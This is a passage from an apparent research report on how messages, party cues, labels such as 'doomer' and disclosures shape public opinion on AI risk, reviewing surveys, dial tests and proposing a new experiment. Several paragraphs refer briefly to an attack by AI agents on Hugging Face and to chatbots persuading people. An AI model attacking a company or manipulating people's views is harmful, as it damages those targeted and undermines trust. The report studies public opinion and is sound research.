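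One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was the third worst at raising their estimates. In an earlier and much smaller round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. AI Impacts admits that the survey was casual, and the main round had only about 45 people per argument. Even so, the results give campaigners reason to be wary of any test that only asks people whether they find a message convincing.

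The argument from expert opinion did worst. This may be because people don't trust experts or, as a commenter under the post suggested, because the argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%. A participant who had started at 24% could reasonably have lowered their estimate after reading that.

People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can change their views much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it. There was no control group, and the attendees weren't typical of the public. Still, the pattern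 among newcomers suggests that a long discussion can change views more than a paragraph can, at least immediately afterwards. Field found that a five-minute reading had almost no effect on AI experts' views.

Two more recent tests measured which warnings work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Their study dates from November 2025, before AI agents had attacked a company.

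Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups held before and after the attack on Hugging Face became widely known. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how much they like what they hear. Engagious ran two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The July script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. The August script described the attack instead, and according to Engagious both sides began to take catastrophic risks seriously. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack before.

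People in all the groups liked a message that started with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then made the attack, and only then raised catastrophe and regulation. In July they also supported six specific measures, including government testing and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives liked these measures more than "more regulation" in general.

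If the change between July and August was real, it's encouraging, because people responded to an event they could check rather than to the fame of the person warning them. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing, so we can't attribute the whole change to the story of the attack. Engagious doesn't say who paid for the research, how many people took part or what scores the messages got. It calls the optimistic script the "opposition" script, which suggests the research was meant to help people who warn about AI.

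A test by the Institute for Family Studies removed the speaker altogether. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, most of them in five Republican states and Michigan, and showed them quotations without names:

| Source of the quotation | Gist | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
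| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks | Government should clear away red tape so that US companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are sceptical of accelerationism. That may be true, but the pope's quotation is much easier to agree with than Andreessen's. Hardly anyone is against moral discernment, and Andreessen himself might agree with the pope's sentence. Agreeing with Andreessen's means accepting that AI is a supreme achievement, that nobody should fear it, and that building it is an obligation. The Institute, which chose the quotations, had also campaigned against federal laws that would override state AI rules.

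Neither the dials nor the quotations show what people believe a month later. The dials record how people react to a sentence as they hear it, in a room with others. Agreement with a quotation shows whether someone likes it on first reading, and they may have had no opinion on the matter before the survey. Given Battiston's result, the safest guess is that most of these reactions fade unless people encounter the message again.

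### Party over policy

In the classic experiment on party loyalty, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) gave American students a description of a welfare programme. The programme was either generous, paying almost $800 a month to a family with one child, or strict, paying $250. When the description mentioned no party, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When it gave the parties' positions, students supported whatever their own party supported, almost regardless of the content. Liberals, for example, backed the strict programme if they thought Democrats did. The students still believed that they had judged the programme on its details.

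If people form opinions about AI the same way, a president who calls the danger a hoax could change his voters' minds a great deal. But the political scientist John Bullock (2011) later found that when people had real information about a policy, it affected them at least as much as their party's position did. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) gave 4,531 Americans arguments on 24 issues and told some of them that their party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the other side. The leader's position often moved people more than the argument did, but the argument was about as persuasive whether or not people were told that their leader opposed it. A Republican who hears Trump dismiss the danger and then reads about the attack on Hugging Face may therefore respond to both. Party positions also affect opinions on issues other than welfare. In two experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) found that people were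 less supportive of a hypothetical trade agreement if their own party opposed it or the other party backed it.

Experiments on AI have come close to this question but have not tested it directly. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied the content of a message about AI and who delivered it. The messages covered racial bias, jobs and the social effects of chatbots. The abstract describes the design but gives no results. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which partisans learned of deceptive uses of AI by candidates of one party or the other. It varied how the parties used AI, not their positions on what should be done about it.

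Verasight (2026) found in June that 48% of Republicans backed a proposal to transfer AI companies' stock even when the pollsters tied it to Bernie Sanders, a socialist. That figure alone doesn't show how many Republicans his name put off, because that depends on how many would have backed the plan without it.

Toscano and Stone did randomise party, but they tested how a position on AI affects support for a candidate, whereas Cohen tested how a party affects support for a position. Toscano and Stone told each participant about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, both groups said they were less likely to vote for Republican candidates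 who wanted to override state AI laws, while in Democratic states Republicans favoured such candidates.

The comparison with welfare has an important weakness, because Cohen's students had known for years what Democrats and Republicans think about welfare, and few people know what they think about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented AI rules that mentioned no party. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first, and left-wing and right-wing participants made similar choices. A party cue might have to create disagreement about AI, whereas liberals and conservatives disagreed about welfare before anyone mentioned a party.

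It isn't obvious whether that makes the cue stronger or weaker. Earlier research summarised in *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025) suggests that people follow political leaders more readily when a subject is complex and when they know little about it. AI fits this description well, as only 24% of Battiston's control group knew that chatbots work by prediction. But voters can't follow a cue that keeps changing. Trump called the danger a hoax and two weeks later signed an accord about superintelligence, and Republican voters may also take cues from others in the party, such as Bannon and Hawley.

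Cohen also measured support for a government programme, not belief about whether AI might kill everyone. People may find it easier to follow their party on what the government should pay than on whether they are going to die.

### What a name can do

The best-known test of a single label comes from the climate debate. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was real, calling it "global warming" for some and "climate change" for others. Among Republicans, 44% said it was real when it was called "global warming" and 60% when it was called "climate change". Among Democrats, the figures were about 87% and 86%. Changing the name alone therefore narrowed the gap between the parties from about 43 points to about 26. Some of the same researchers found the effect again in a later national survey. Villar and Krosnick (2011) asked how serious the problem was.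 Republicans took "climate change" more seriously and Democrats took "global warming" more seriously, so the name made little difference overall.

Part of this may be sensible. A cold winter counts against warming but not against change, so the two questions are slightly different. A survey that compared "AI safety" with "AI security" would also be asking two slightly different questions. The analogy is even looser for "doomer", which is a name for a person rather than a problem.

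Two experiments on persuasion by AI are closer to the topic of this report. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 people read a message in favour of a policy. Some learned that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some learned nothing about the author. The message persuaded all three groups about equally. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, and participants who saw the warning argued back more.

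So a label that only describes the source may have very little effect, while one that places the source on the opposing side makes the message less persuasive, though it still kept nearly three-quarters of its effect. "Doomer" could be either kind of label. To someone who has never followed the debate, it may only mean a pessimist, but to someone with "e/acc" in his display name, it means an opponent.

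### Admitting an interest

Many people would like company heads to state their financial interests whenever they talk about AI. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effects of this kind of disclosure. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. In some cases, the guesser knew that the adviser profited from a high guess.

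Advisers who did not disclose this interest suggested about $20 on average. Those who disclosed it suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt that the guesser had been fairly warned. Guessers discounted the advice too little, so disclosure raised their guesses from about $17 to about $18 and left them worse off. The same team got similar results in later experiments. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that disclosure can also help, because advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest often avoided one if they had to disclose it.

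In the coin game, everyone could see which direction of bias to expect. But a listener who learns that the head of an AI company owns billions of dollars of its shares doesn't know whether to discount his warnings or his reassurances. Still, the experiment suggests that she shouldn't be less skeptical of him because he disclosed the shares.

### The missing experiment

A good test of "doomer" needs to compare it with other descriptions as well as with no description. Four equal, randomly assigned groups would read a real researcher's call for outside testing of AI models. One group would read nothing else about her, and each of the others would also read one description of her: "an AI doomer", "a crank", or "a researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%". Everyone would then guess her views on other questions and give their own opinion of outside testing. If "doomer" has no more effect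 than "crank", it works as an insult. If it makes people guess wrongly that she wants to ban AI, it misleads them about her views as well.

The experimenters would have to ask participants again after two months, given what happened to Battiston's effects. If opinion is evenly divided, they would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between them. Finding out whether a label moves Republicans five points more than it moves Democrats would take about 12,500 people in all, more than Hoes and Gilardi had in three studies.

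One registered experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, may help with the question of identity. Participants state what they expect from AI, think about an identity such as their economic one, and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. Fieldwork was planned for 21 August to 1 November 2026, a period that began before Coxon resigned and ended well after Trump's posts.

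A test of party cues on AI would have an advantage over Cohen's, because he had to invent his parties' positions. Prominent Republicans disagree about AI, so researchers could truthfully tell some Republicans that Trump calls the danger a hoax and others that Bannon wants the government to approve powerful models before release. Another version could build on Toscano and Stone, who have already collected responses to five quotations shown without names. It would only need to show the same quotations to a new sample, with the names included for a random half.
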